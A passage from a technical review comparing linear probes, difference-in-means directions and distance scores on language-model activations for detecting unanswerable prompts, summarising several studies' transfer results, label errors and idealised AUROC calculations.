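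They also tested whether the model uses the information. They removed from Flan-UL2's last-layer activations everything that allows a linear classifier to separate answerable from unanswerable SQuAD 2.0 prompts. F1 for the model's own abstentions fell from 50% to 31%. The share of answerable questions with an exactly correct answer also fell, from 87% to 82%, so the removal harmed more than abstention. The larger effect on abstention still suggests that the model relies partly on the direction the probe uses.

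In their plots of the activations, unanswerable prompts that the model went on to answer lay between the answerable prompts and the ones it identified as unanswerable. A gate is most useful on these in-between prompts, but a linear probe probably classifies them less accurately than its average score suggests.

### A single direction on four datasets

In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2026) compared logistic regression with the difference-in-means direction on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They used Slobodkin and colleagues' three datasets and added RepLiQA. The questions in RepLiQA are about documents written for the dataset on subjects absent from the web, so a model can't answer them from memory. Each dataset supplied 1,200 training, 800 validation and 2,000 test prompts, half of them unanswerable. Every prompt included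 an instruction to reply "unanswerable" if the passage did not contain the answer.

Their method computes a difference-in-means direction from the training prompts at every layer, and at each of the chat-template tokens between the user's text and the answer. To choose among these candidates, it adds each one to the activation at its own layer and position while the model processes the validation prompts. It then measures how likely the model becomes to start its reply with "un", the first token of "unanswerable". If pᵢ is that probability for validation prompt i, the candidate's steering score is the average of

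log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)).

The candidate with the highest average becomes the detector. It uses the threshold that comes closest, on the validation set, to catching 100% of unanswerable prompts with a false alarm rate of 0%.

On matched data, logistic regression did slightly better than the direction, catching 87% of unanswerable prompts on Llama 3 (against 83.6%) and 86.4% on Gemma 3 (against 81.9%). On datasets that neither detector had been fitted on, recall fell by an average of 30.2 percentage points for logistic regression and 7.4 points for the direction.

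Recall alone exaggerates that difference, because a detector can raise its recall by flagging more prompts, whether or not they are answerable. Lavi and colleagues also report macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for unanswerable and answerable prompts, so it penalises false alarms. The unseen-data columns in the table below show averages over the twelve combinations of training and test dataset in their results.

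| Model and detector | Recall, matched | Recall, unseen | Macro-F1, matched | Macro-F1, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, logistic regression | 87% | 56% | 87% | 66% |
| Llama 3, direction | 84% | 72% | 84% | 69% |
| Llama 3, direction with new threshold | – | 82% | – | 82% |
| Gemma 3, logistic regression | 86% | 57% | 88% | 69% |
| Gemma 3, direction | 82% | 78% | 82% | 73% |
| Gemma 3, direction with new threshold | – | 78% | – | 79% |

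With its original threshold, the direction beats logistic regression on unseen data by 16 to 21 points in recall but only 3 to 4 points in macro-F1. MuSiQue accounts for much of this difference. It is the one test dataset where logistic regression transferred better, by 12.2 points of macro-F1 on Llama 3 and 8.4 on Gemma 3, despite the direction's high recall there. When fitted on SQuAD 2.0, the Llama 3 direction flagged 98% of MuSiQue's unanswerable prompts as unanswerable, but also 84% of the answerable ones.

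The direction from MuSiQue had the opposite problem. With Llama 3, it raised almost no false alarms on SQuAD 2.0 but detected only 18.5% of the unanswerable prompts. Both answerable and unanswerable MuSiQue prompts evidently score higher than SQuAD 2.0 prompts, perhaps because MuSiQue questions combine facts from several paragraphs. A threshold that suits one dataset is therefore far too high or too low for the other.

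Lavi and colleagues largely fixed this by keeping each direction and setting a new threshold on the validation prompts of the dataset under test. On Llama 3, the MuSiQue direction then flagged 78% of SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable prompts, and wrongly flagged 13% of the answerable ones. Across test datasets, the new thresholds improved performance by 2.7 to 23.7 points, which brought the transferred directions to within 2.6 points, on average, of directions fitted on the test dataset itself. One of the twelve Llama 3 results is doubtful, because the main results give the NQ direction a macro-F1 of 77% on MuSiQue with the new threshold, but the per-class scores in the appendix of the 2025 version average only 58%.

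The comparison with logistic regression is uneven here because only the direction received a new threshold. With that threshold, the direction was significantly more accurate than logistic regression in 11 of the 12 transfer tests on Llama 3 and 10 of 12 on Gemma 3. With the original thresholds, it was significantly more accurate in 7 of 12 on each model. The logistic regression trained on MuSiQue caught just 11% of SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable prompts on Llama 3, which may also be mostly a threshold problem. AUROC on the unseen datasets would show whether logistic regression ranks the prompts worse or only needs a different threshold.

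Recalibration also requires labelled prompts: the new thresholds used 800 from each test dataset, as many as Slobodkin and colleagues used to train a probe. Setting a single threshold should take far fewer, but a builder who already has 800 labelled prompts from the new source could train a new probe instead.

### Why the simpler direction may transfer better

The difference-in-means direction has as many components as logistic regression has weights, but each component is calculated separately, as the difference between two class averages. Logistic regression adjusts all its weights together to fit the labels. In Lavi and colleagues' experiments, it had more than 4,000 weights on Llama 3 and 2,000 labelled prompts, including the validation set. With that many weights, it can fit any combination of features that happens to separate the classes in one dataset.

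The two-number example shows how this can hurt. Suppose the second number, which varies little and therefore separates the classes well, reflects a habit of the people who wrote the training questions. In a new dataset without that habit, only the gap on the first number remains. AUROC then drops from 0.94 to 0.62 for logistic regression, which relied mainly on the second number, but only from 0.81 to 0.76 for the difference in means. If the gap on the first number disappears instead, logistic regression keeps an AUROC of 0.90 and the difference in means falls to 0.57. The simpler direction transfers better only if the cues that disappear are the ones that vary little, which the mathematics does not guarantee.

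Cross-validation within one dataset can't detect whether a probe relies on quirks of that dataset, because those quirks also help on the held-out prompts. It may even favour a smaller penalty λ, which lets the probe rely on them more. A builder with several labelled datasets could choose λ by holding out one whole dataset at a time. This would also show whether a strongly penalised logistic regression closes the gap with the difference in means on unseen datasets.

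Selecting the direction by its causal effect also helps guard against directions that separate the two classes but only carry the style of the questions. A purely stylistic direction should have little influence on whether the model says "unanswerable", so the steering score should rank it low. The selection was also stable across datasets. Lavi and colleagues obtained layer 16 of 32 and the last prompt token for all four datasets on Llama 3, and layer 26 or 27 of 48 on Gemma 3. Cross-validated accuracy can select quite different layers when the datasets change, as the shifts in the work of Kamiński and colleagues show.

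A strong causal effect still doesn't prove that the direction represents answerability. A large enough push along it made the models abstain on 96.8% of unanswerable prompts, but also on 95.2% of answerable ones. A direction that encoded only "reply with the word unanswerable" would have the same effect. But there is good evidence that the direction detects more than the model's own decision to abstain. Llama 3 abstained on 42% of RepLiQA's unanswerable questions when its prompt allowed it to, while the direction caught 96% of them. On Gemma 3, however, the model's own abstentions matched the direction's macro-F1 on NQ and beat it by 3 points on MuSiQue.

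Selecting a direction requires labelled data, even though the steering score itself does not use labels. Each candidate direction is the difference between the means of two labelled groups, the validation set contains equal numbers from both, and the threshold is set using that set's labels. The procedure used 2,000 labelled prompts per dataset, the same number as logistic regression. It also relies on a prompt that tells the model which word to use when it abstains. Without that instruction, the steering score would have no obvious token to measure, and the activations might differ from those used to fit the direction.

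The two detectors differ in both the fitting rule and how the layer is chosen, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Lavi and colleagues took their logistic regression from Slobodkin and colleagues, who applied it to the last layer. If Lavi and colleagues did the same, part of the logistic regression's weakness on unseen data may come from the layer. Training both detectors at layer 16 would separate the effect of the fitting rule from that of the layer. Adding a second direction from another layer and position raised average F1 by only 0.2 points after recalibration.

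### Prompts without a passage, and wrong labels

Lavi and colleagues also tested their passage-based directions on SelfAware, whose unanswerable questions concern unsettled or subjective matters, and on CREPE, a set of forum questions with false premises. With the original thresholds, F1 was 46–57% on SelfAware and 36–46% on CREPE. New thresholds raised these ranges to 71–79% and 59–62%. The SelfAware result is encouraging, but differences in wording could explain some of it, since word counts alone separate that dataset's two classes well. On CREPE, the directions are probably too weak to use for deciding when to abstain.

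Some of the direction's apparent mistakes on the passage datasets were labelling errors. The same researchers inspected 100 prompts that the direction had misclassified, half from SQuAD 2.0 and half from NQ. They judged 53 to be real failures of the direction and 26 to have the wrong label. Another 12 were labelled answerable, and their passages contained the answer but did not clearly connect it to the question. The remaining 9 had confusing grammar or needed the article's title.

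Of the 26 wrong labels, 18 were in NQ. This is expected, because swapping in the most similar paragraph sometimes brings in another answer. For example, a question about where the ileum is was labelled unanswerable, although its passage describes the ileum as the third and final part of the small intestine. The direction misclassified about a fifth of NQ prompts, so if 18 in 50 of those errors are due to wrong labels, at least about 7% of all NQ labels are wrong. No detector can score much above 93% on such data without learning the labelling errors.

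Wrong labels in the training set affect the two methods differently. If a random 7% of the labels in each class are wrong, the difference-in-means direction becomes 14% shorter on average but still points the same way, so the ranking of new prompts hardly changes. A lightly penalised logistic regression with more weights than prompts can adjust its weights to fit the mislabelled examples too. NQ's label errors cluster where the replacement paragraph resembles the original, and non-random errors like these can also change the difference-in-means direction.

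## Comparing the two on prompts like the training data

On prompts like the training data, a probe has one clear advantage over a distance score. It learns from labels the direction in which unanswerable prompts differ from answerable ones, whereas a distance score counts deviations in every direction. An idealised calculation shows how much this can matter and identifies the quantities that decide the outcome, although real activations break several of its assumptions.

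### An idealised calculation

Suppose the answerable and the unanswerable prompts each form a Gaussian cloud of activations with d numbers. The two clouds have the same covariance matrix Σ, and their means differ by δ. Multiplying every activation by Σ^(−1/2), a step called whitening, gives each cloud a variance of 1 in every direction and removes all correlations. The two means are then

D = √(δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ)

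standard deviations apart. A prompt's Mahalanobis distance becomes its ordinary squared distance from the answerable mean.

A probe scores a prompt by its position along one direction. Let θ be the angle between that direction and the line from the answerable mean to the unanswerable mean. Answerable prompts then score 0 on average and unanswerable ones D cos θ, both with a variance of 1. The difference between the scores of a random unanswerable and a random answerable prompt has a mean of D cos θ and a variance of 2. AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive, which is Φ(D cos θ/√2), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. The best probe has θ = 0 and reaches

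AUROC = Φ(D/√2).

*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) lists this formula among the textbook results it builds on. The formula only requires the scores along the probe's direction to be Gaussian.

The distance score adds up d squares. For an answerable prompt, each square has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so the sum has a mean of d and a variance of 2d. For an unanswerable prompt, the square along the line between the means is (z + D)², where z is a standard normal variable. Its mean is 1 + D² and its variance is 2 + 4D², so the whole sum has a mean of d + D² and a variance of 2d + 4D². The difference between a random unanswerable and a random answerable prompt therefore has a mean of D² and a variance of 4d + 4D². With many dimensions it is close to Gaussian, which gives

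AUROC ≈ Φ(D² / (2√(d + D²))).

The number of dimensions, d, appears in this formula but not in the probe's. With D = 3 and d = 4,096, the mean shift adds 9 to a sum that already varies by about 90 from prompt to prompt.

| Position of the unanswerable prompts | d | Best probe | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations away, along the probe's direction | 4,096 | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| The same, in 50 directions that keep the whole separation | 50 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
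| 12 standard deviations away, at right angles to the probe's direction | 4,096 | 0.50 | 0.87 |

The class means would have to be almost 17 standard deviations apart for the distance score to match the probe's 0.98 with 4,096 dimensions. Reducing the dimensions helps, but the 0.72 in the second row holds only if the reduction loses none of the separation, which a builder can't check without labels.

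Relative Mahalanobis distance can avoid this dilution. If the reference set and its background have the same covariance, the probe formula applies, with θ now the angle between the shift towards the background and the shift towards unanswerable prompts. At 60 degrees and D = 3, AUROC would be 0.86. If the background lies in an unrelated direction, the score performs close to chance. If it lies on the opposite side, the score ranks prompts in the wrong order.

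The last row of the table shows a case where distance does better than the probe. A kind of unanswerable prompt that was missing from the probe's training data shifts the activations at right angles to the probe's direction, which leaves the probe's scores unchanged but raises the distance by 144 on average. Distance only helps here because the shift is large. A shift of 3 in the same direction would leave the probe at 0.50 and the distance at 0.53, so neither would be useful. The advantage also depends on the missing labels, since a probe trained on examples of the new kind would separate them from answerable prompts almost perfectly at a shift of 12.

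### How real activations differ from the ideal

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) tests the probe's side of this calculation on false text. It used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets that supply factual and hallucinated versions of their texts. The probes classified each text as factual or hallucinated from the activation at its last token. The target was therefore whether an existing text was true, not whether a prompt has an answer. AUROC averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset was as follows:

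| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference-in-means direction alone | 0.834 |
| Linear discriminant analysis with shrinkage | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression without a penalty | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression with a strong penalty | 0.952 |
| Whitening first, then logistic regression with a penalty | 0.790 |
| Activations with the difference-in-means direction removed | 0.499 |

The paper's main claim is that a single mean shift carries most of the signal. The figure of 0.834 supports this, since it is about three quarters of the way from guessing to the best probe. The fall to 0.499 is little evidence for it, because removing the difference between the class means leaves the two classes with the same mean in every remaining direction, and a linear probe then falls to about 0.5 on any dataset.

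The remaining directions still help the full probe, which beats the mean shift alone by 0.12. They contain no mean difference, but their variation correlates with variation along the mean shift, so the probe can use them to cancel some of the noise. Linear discriminant analysis does this with the direction Σ⁻¹δ, the best one in the idealised calculation. Shrinkage pulls the estimated covariance matrix towards a simpler form, which makes it more reliable when examples are scarce. Linear discriminant analysis with shrinkage closed 73% of the gap between the mean shift and the best probe. Lee, Seo and Lim conclude that most of the apparent complexity comes from the difficulty of estimating a large covariance matrix.

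The idealised formulas also assume that the means and the covariance are known exactly, so they overstate performance most when these have to be estimated. With 200 labelled texts or fewer, logistic regression on all the activation values did worse than a classifier restricted to three label-guided directions, and it did better only from 500 texts. Whitening magnifies the directions with the least variance, which are mostly noise when the sample is limited. It lowered the probe's AUROC by 0.16 even though the probe used labels to choose its directions. This suggests that Mahalanobis distance will be hurt in particular, because it applies the same rescaling without labels to correct for it.

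The Gaussian assumption is a better approximation than formal tests suggest. Tests rejected normality for both classes in all nine combinations, but with thousands of texts, such tests reject normality even when the deviations are small. Along the mean shift, the gap between the classes was 1.2 to 1.6 standard deviations. The probe formula converts that to an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.87, the same range as the measured values. Ying and colleagues likewise found that scores along a probe's direction were largely Gaussian within each class.

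By the same formula, an AUROC of 0.952 corresponds to a D of about 2.4, so the 3 in the example is somewhat high. However, Ying and colleagues report values of D above 20 on all their tasks, which include recognising true statements and classifying gender. If D were 20, a distance score over 4,096 dimensions would reach an AUROC of 0.999, and labels would hardly matter. Those values are probably too high, because the class means and covariances came from the data used to train the probes. With a true D of 20, the best probe would also make almost no errors on new data. AUROC on held-out prompts is a better guide to the separation that a detector can use.

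The results of Lee, Seo and Lim also suggest how much reducing the number of dimensions can help. Logistic regression on only the 100 directions with the most variance still reached an AUROC of 0.929, so choosing directions without labels kept most of the separation. But that AUROC corresponds to a D of 2.1, and at that D the idealised distance over 100 dimensions reaches an AUROC of just 0.58.

The distance score is most sensitive to the assumption of equal covariance. Suppose the class means are identical, but unanswerable prompts have 1% more variance than answerable ones in each of the 4,096 directions. The distance score then reaches 0.62, more than it gets from a mean shift of three standard deviations. With 1% less variance it drops to 0.37, and with 2% less to 0.26. A linear probe stays at 0.5 in all three cases. A distance score may therefore respond more to a class's spread than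 to its mean, and it can rank prompts backwards, which cannot happen under the idealised formula.

The study of false text offers weak evidence that differences in spread added little. A small neural network, which could in principle have used them, scored within 0.002 of logistic regression in every combination. The evidence is weak because a network of that size might not learn to add up thousands of small squared terms.

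The formula also treats the d squares as independent. Real activations differ in overall length, which raises or lowers many squares together. If these length differences alone made squared distances vary by 10% from prompt to prompt, the distance score's AUROC for D = 3 would fall from 0.53 to 0.51.

A close match also requires the same kind of text, whether ready-made or generated by the model. In a small test with a chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.943 on the ready-made texts of TruthfulQA. The mean-shift direction from those texts reached only 0.477, slightly below chance, on 817 answers that the model had generated itself. Lee, Seo and Lim ruled out text length as an explanation for their main results but accept that other artefacts of ready-made pairs could remain.

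### Distance scores and a trained classifier on answer quality

Vazhentsev and colleagues provide the closest thing to a direct comparison, because they tested both unlabelled distances and a trained classifier on the same eleven datasets. They used Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on tasks ranging from summarising news to school maths, and used PRR to measure how well each method predicted the quality of the model's answers.

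The whole-sequence versions of Mahalanobis distance, relative Mahalanobis distance and robust density estimation, which use the average activation of an answer, mostly had a PRR close to or below zero, no better than random rejection. They did better on GSM8k, a set of school maths problems, but still did not beat sequence probability. Sequence probability is the probability that the model assigned to its own answer, and it requires neither labels nor a reference set.

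Measuring a distance for every token and then averaging the distances worked better than averaging the activations first on every dataset except SamSum, a set of chat summaries, where all versions performed about equally. A few unusual tokens can be lost in an average activation but still raise the average distance. But part of the improvement came from labels, because the best versions used only good answers as their reference set.

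SAPLMA, the trained classifier in the comparison, takes an activation from the middle layer as input and learns from answers labelled by quality. The table compares it with sequence probability on eight of the datasets. Quality was measured by accuracy for GSM8k and MMLU, and by AlignScore for the others.

| Dataset | Llama, sequence probability | Llama, SAPLMA | Gemma, sequence probability | Gemma, SAPLMA |
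|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum (news summaries) | −0.13 | 0.13 | −0.14 | 0.19 |
| MedQUAD (medical questions) | 0.36 | 0.49 | −0.07 | 0.25 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| CoQA (questions on a passage) | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| GSM8k (school maths) | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
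| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.54 |

(Plain-text copies of the paper's tables can lose their minus signs, so that −0.128 appears as 128. The negative reading is almost certainly right, because one column marks 0.372 as second best while another entry in it reads 384.)

SAPLMA had a positive PRR on every dataset with both models, while the whole-sequence distances fell far short of that. Labels evidently helped on matched data, but SAPLMA also differs from the distances in other ways. It is a small neural network rather than a linear probe, though its non-linearity probably doesn't explain its advantage, because Lee, Seo and Lim found that SAPLMA did worse than a well-regularised logistic regression on their false texts (0.919 against 0.952).

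SAPLMA, which is trained on labels, did not always beat the model's own confidence, measured by sequence probability. It did better in 11 of the 16 comparisons for each model, with some datasets compared on two quality measures. Sequence probability did better on all the short-answer datasets (CoQA, SciQ and TriviaQA). However, it can only be computed after the model has written its answer, which gives it an unfair advantage over any detector that runs beforehand. It is also unclear how much it would help with unanswerable prompts, because a model can give a made-up answer with high probability.

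### Distance scores among 46 uncertainty estimators

Agnimo and colleagues compared 46 ways of estimating a model's uncertainty on four tasks, using Mistral 7B and the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2. An error was a statement unsupported by the supplied text in RAGTruth, a wrong short answer in PreciseWikiQA, and a long answer with too few supported claims in LongWiki. NonExistentRefusal asks about things that don't exist, and the error was to answer as if they did.

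The distance scores were among the worst estimators in the study. Mahalanobis distance and its relative version each ranked in the bottom five in 10 of the 12 task-model combinations, and robust density estimation did in 7. The table shows AUROC averaged over the three models.

| Score | RAGTruth | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | NonExistentRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
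| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Robust density estimation | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Sequence probability | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Number of tokens in the answer | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

Agnimo and colleagues suggest that hallucinated answers come from the same model as correct ones, so their activations need not be unusual. That would explain an AUROC near 0.5, but not one of 0.27. An AUROC that low means errors were usually closer to the centre of the reference set than correct answers were.

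One reason may be that the reference sets apparently included wrong answers as well as correct ones. In the test data, 57% to 96% of answers were wrong, depending on the task and model. If the training examples had similar error rates, most of the reference set was wrong answers, and correct answers were the unusual ones. But this can't be the main cause. With a separation of a few standard deviations in thousands of dimensions, the effect would push AUROC only slightly below 0.5, and on PreciseWikiQA, AUROC never fell below 0.48 despite error rates of 86% or more.

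Answer length is a more promising explanation. These scores average the activations of all the tokens in an answer, and an average over many tokens tends to vary less than an average over a few, so long answers should lie closer to the centre. Long answers also contained more errors in some tasks. For Llama 2 13B on RAGTruth, the error rate rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of answers to 85% in the longest. Length predicted errors best in RAGTruth and NonExistentRefusal, the same two tasks where Mahalanobis distance did worst. LongWiki fits this explanation less well, because length did not predict errors there and the distance still scored 0.40. A score that uses only the last prompt token would not average over the answer, so these results may understate how well it could work.

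NonExistentRefusal is the task closest to the abstention problem, but all of its questions are unanswerable. It therefore tests whether a score can predict which questions the model will fail to reject, not whether it can detect unanswerable prompts. The models failed to reject 83% to 96% of the questions. A detector that correctly flagged every question would have an AUROC of only 0.5. Results for Mahalanobis distance also varied widely between models on this task, with a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.18.

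The table of estimators shows that fitting a distance score on examples from the same task is not enough to make the score useful. The table includes no trained probe, so it can't show how much labels would have helped.

### The missing test on unanswerable prompts

We found no published study that tests a distance score and a trained probe on the same unanswerable prompts, so the evidence for each comes from separate experiments. Kamiński and colleagues, Slobodkin and colleagues, and Lavi and colleagues report matched-data results for probes. The only evidence for distance scores is Du's small comparison of maths and factual questions.

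A probe is therefore probably the better choice on matched data if labels are available, but the size of its advantage is unknown. The idealised calculation and the measurements of answer quality both suggest a large gap. The gap could be smaller for unanswerable prompts, which may differ from answerable ones in ways that wrong answers don't differ from right ones. For example, questions about impossible objects might lie far enough from ordinary questions for a distance score to detect most of them.

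A fair test would use activations from the same layer and prompt token for both detectors, and would fit the distance score on the answerable half of the probe's training data. It would also need minimal pairs, because on SelfAware and KUQ a distance score, like a probe, could do well by separating questions by their source. Minimal pairs remove most of the differences due to source. They are also the hardest case for a distance score, because the two prompts in a pair should have similar activations in most directions.

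## Testing a probe on other datasets and other kinds of unanswerability

The builder has to apply a probe, unchanged, to questions from another source, because matched data can't show whether the probe has learned answerability or the quirks of one dataset.

### Freezing the probe and changing the dataset

Kamiński and colleagues ran this test on six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. They used two datasets for each of three kinds of unanswerability: SUM and UMWP for maths problems that lack a needed condition, SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue for passages that lack the fact needed to answer, and SelfAware and KUQ for questions that nobody can answer.

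For each model, they trained a probe on one dataset, froze the probe and its standardisation, and used it to score every prompt in the other five. Repeating this for all six datasets gives a six-by-six grid, with matched results on the diagonal and 30 transfer results off it. All the probes for one model use the same layer, the one with the highest average matched AUROC. They chose this layer without using the transfer results, but they did use labels from all the datasets.

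| Training and test data | AUROC across the six models |
|---|---|
| Same dataset, averaged over datasets | 0.94–0.98 |
| SUM and UMWP, either direction | 0.77–0.97 |
| SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, either direction | 0.77–0.90 |
| Maths and SQuAD 2.0, layer chosen on four datasets | 0.66–0.94 |
| Maths and SQuAD 2.0, layer chosen on six datasets | 0.38–0.94 |
| Maths and MuSiQue, layer chosen on six datasets | 0.17–0.90 |
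| SelfAware to SUM | 0.46–0.57 |

Probes transferred between two datasets of the same kind in every model and in both directions. Vocabulary can't explain much of this, because the word-count baseline fails on SUM and MuSiQue even when trained on them. Still, transfer reduces detection by more than the drop in AUROC suggests. If the scores of both classes are Gaussian with equal spread, a gate with a 10% false-alarm rate catches 88% of unanswerable prompts at an AUROC of 0.96, 57% at 0.85 and 41% at 0.77.

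The passage results help explain why the logistic regression that Lavi and colleagues trained on MuSiQue missed most of SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable prompts. The same transfer has an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.90 in the six newer models. Although the models and prompts differ, the misses now seem more likely to come from a badly placed threshold than from poor ranking.

Transfer from one kind of unanswerability to another depended heavily on the model and the layer. When Kamiński and colleagues chose the layer using four datasets (SUM, UMWP, SQuAD 2.0 and SelfAware), every transfer between maths and SQuAD 2.0 was better than chance. When they added KUQ and MuSiQue, the chosen layer changed in three of the six models, and the lowest of these results fell from 0.66 to 0.38. The lowest result between maths and MuSiQue was 0.17, which means the probe ranked the prompts almost backwards. Performance on matched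 training and test data did not predict these results.

Training a probe on several kinds of unanswerable question may help it detect a new kind. Kamiński and colleagues also pooled the four core datasets, trained a probe on all but one kind, and tested it on the kind left out. In Qwen3.6-27B, Ministral 3 8B, Granite 4.1 8B and both Gemma 4 models, the pooled probe reached 0.87–0.94 on SQuAD 2.0, 0.68–0.86 on SelfAware and 0.67–0.80 on maths. These figures are upper bounds because each comes from the layer that did best on the kind left out, and someone building a probe for an unfamiliar kind would not know which layer to use.

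### Questions that nobody can answer

The SelfAware probe reaches an AUROC of about 0.995 on its own dataset and roughly 0.5 on SUM. One possible explanation is that the models represent "nobody knows this" separately from "this problem lacks a number". Before their first transfer run, Kamiński and colleagues had decided to call the kinds of unanswerability separate if transfer AUROC averaged 0.65 or less, or fell at least 0.20 below matched performance. Four of the six models met this rule, two of them narrowly, and all six met it when each probe's layer was chosen using only its own training data. Because the rule averages over the whole grid, they also examined the SelfAware result more closely.

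The test with shuffled labels rules out overfitting as the reason for the 0.995 result, but the probe could still be using a shortcut in the wording, because shuffling the labels also breaks the link between wording and label.

The SelfAware probe may have learned a shortcut, since word counts alone reach 0.94 on SelfAware. A probe that had learned to recognise SelfAware's quiz-style answerable questions would score about 0.5 on SUM, where the answerable and unanswerable questions are competition problems that differ in one condition. The SelfAware probe does score about 0.5 there. SUM isn't too hard for a probe trained on another dataset, because the UMWP probe scores at least 0.77 on it.

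The KUQ probe, meant as a second check, also did poorly on SUM in most models. But KUQ doesn't control for the shortcut in SelfAware, because it has the same one. A word-count classifier trained on either dataset reaches 0.89–0.91 on the other.

Kamiński and colleagues next tried to remove the effect of wording from the activations. They fitted a map on the training prompts alone to predict each activation from the prompt's word frequencies, then subtracted the prediction. Probes trained on the remainder still reached 0.81–0.92 on SelfAware, so word frequencies did not account for the whole signal. The table shows how the subtraction affected transfer, and its last two columns compare directions in the activations.

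| Model | SelfAware to SUM | Same, words removed | KUQ to SUM, six-dataset layer | KUQ to SUM, four-dataset layer | Angle gap, raw | Angle gap, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.68 | +5.2° | −2.1° |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.65 | +8.2° | −0.4° |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.75 | +5.8° | −1.8° |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.45 | +6.2° | −2.4° |
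| Ministral 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.60 | +15.9° | +0.6° |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.71 | +10.0° | +1.4° |

In three models, removing the words raised transfer to 0.77–0.80, about as high as the weakest transfer between the two maths sets. The activations of those models evidently contained a signal that works on maths, and the probe had missed it because the SelfAware questions were easier to separate by vocabulary. In Granite, transfer stayed close to chance. The procedure leaves behind cues that word frequencies don't capture, such as sentence structure, and it removes words like "ever" or "will" that may be part of what makes a question unanswerable.

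If questions that nobody can answer had their own representation, a SelfAware probe should also transfer better to KUQ than to maths. With the words removed, it did so in four models, but the difference was only 0.02 in three of them. In both Gemma models, it transferred better to maths.

Kamiński and colleagues calculated the angle gaps from difference-in-means directions. They measured the angle between the direction for questions that nobody can answer and the plane containing the maths and passage directions, then subtracted the angle between the maths and passage directions. The gap was positive in all six models, which suggests that questions nobody can answer have a separate direction. After whitening, the gap vanished or became slightly negative. Using MuSiQue instead of SQuAD 2.0 as the passage dataset also made the gap negative in both Gemma models, even without whitening.

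The whitened result is weaker evidence against separation than it appears. Whitening magnifies estimation noise, and noisy directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular whatever they represent, so all the angles approach 90 degrees and any gap shrinks. Noise alone would make the gap slightly negative, because a random direction lies a little closer to a plane than to a single line.

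Kamiński and colleagues call the question unresolved, which seems right. Each sign of a separate representation disappears in some models after a reasonable change to the analysis, yet Granite keeps a low transfer score even with the words removed. They wrote down each decision rule before running the corresponding test, but sometimes only minutes before, and they kept the record themselves. They also amended the rule for KUQ before running that test. Settling the question would require a dataset of questions that nobody can answer, each matched in wording to an answerable one. Whatever the reason, an ordinary probe trained on SelfAware can't detect a missing condition in a maths problem, and a builder can act on that without waiting for such a dataset.

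### How much a probe adds to the words

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* reports independent evidence on the same shortcut from five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. On SelfAware, word counts reached an AUROC of 0.87 and probes reached 0.97–0.99. On CREPE, whose two classes of question come from the same forum and similar dates, word counts reached only 0.59. Logistic regression trained on CREPE reached 0.69–0.73, and the difference in means reached 0.74–0.78.

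The paper concludes that most of the near-perfect separation on SelfAware is specific to that benchmark. That is probably true, but the two datasets also contain different kinds of unanswerability. A forum question with a false premise may be harder to recognize as unanswerable than a question about the meaning of life.

The transfer results are more encouraging than those on SUM. The SelfAware probes scored 0.65–0.70 on CREPE without retraining, only slightly below logistic regression trained on CREPE itself. With Gemma 2 2B, the SelfAware probe also scored 0.76 on a set of factual questions about real and invented countries, and a probe trained on that set scored 0.64 on SelfAware. The invented countries are a fairly easy test, since using the model's confidence in its own answers to detect them scored 0.90. But the unanswerable questions there share no vocabulary with SelfAware's, so the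 probe must have learned something besides the words.

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) credits a probe only with the amount by which it beats the best classifier that sees the prompt but no activations. He wrote 784 factual questions and compared probes with four such classifiers. One used word frequencies, another used numerical features of the text, a third added the question's topic, and the fourth also added its expected difficulty. On Qwen3-1.7B, a probe for whether the answer would be correct beat the best classifier by 2.4 percentage points of accuracy, which is within the variation between test folds. A probe that separated upcoming refusals from wrong answers beat the best classifier by 7.4 points on the same model and 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B.

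The rule applies just as well to unanswerability, though it is not one of Kazei's targets. In the experiments of Kamiński and colleagues, the SelfAware probe beats word counts by about 0.05 of AUROC, while the maths and passage probes beat them by 0.44 to 0.72. The SelfAware probe has the highest matched score, but its results give the weakest evidence that activations are needed. If live prompts resemble SelfAware, the builder could use a word-count classifier, which takes less compute and also works with models that expose only text.

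A probe can beat a classifier trained on word counts by a large margin without detecting answerability, because activations also encode syntax, topic and tone, and any of these can differ between two sources of questions. The margin is most informative on minimal pairs, where the answerable and unanswerable questions are nearly identical.

### A SQuAD probe on four other datasets

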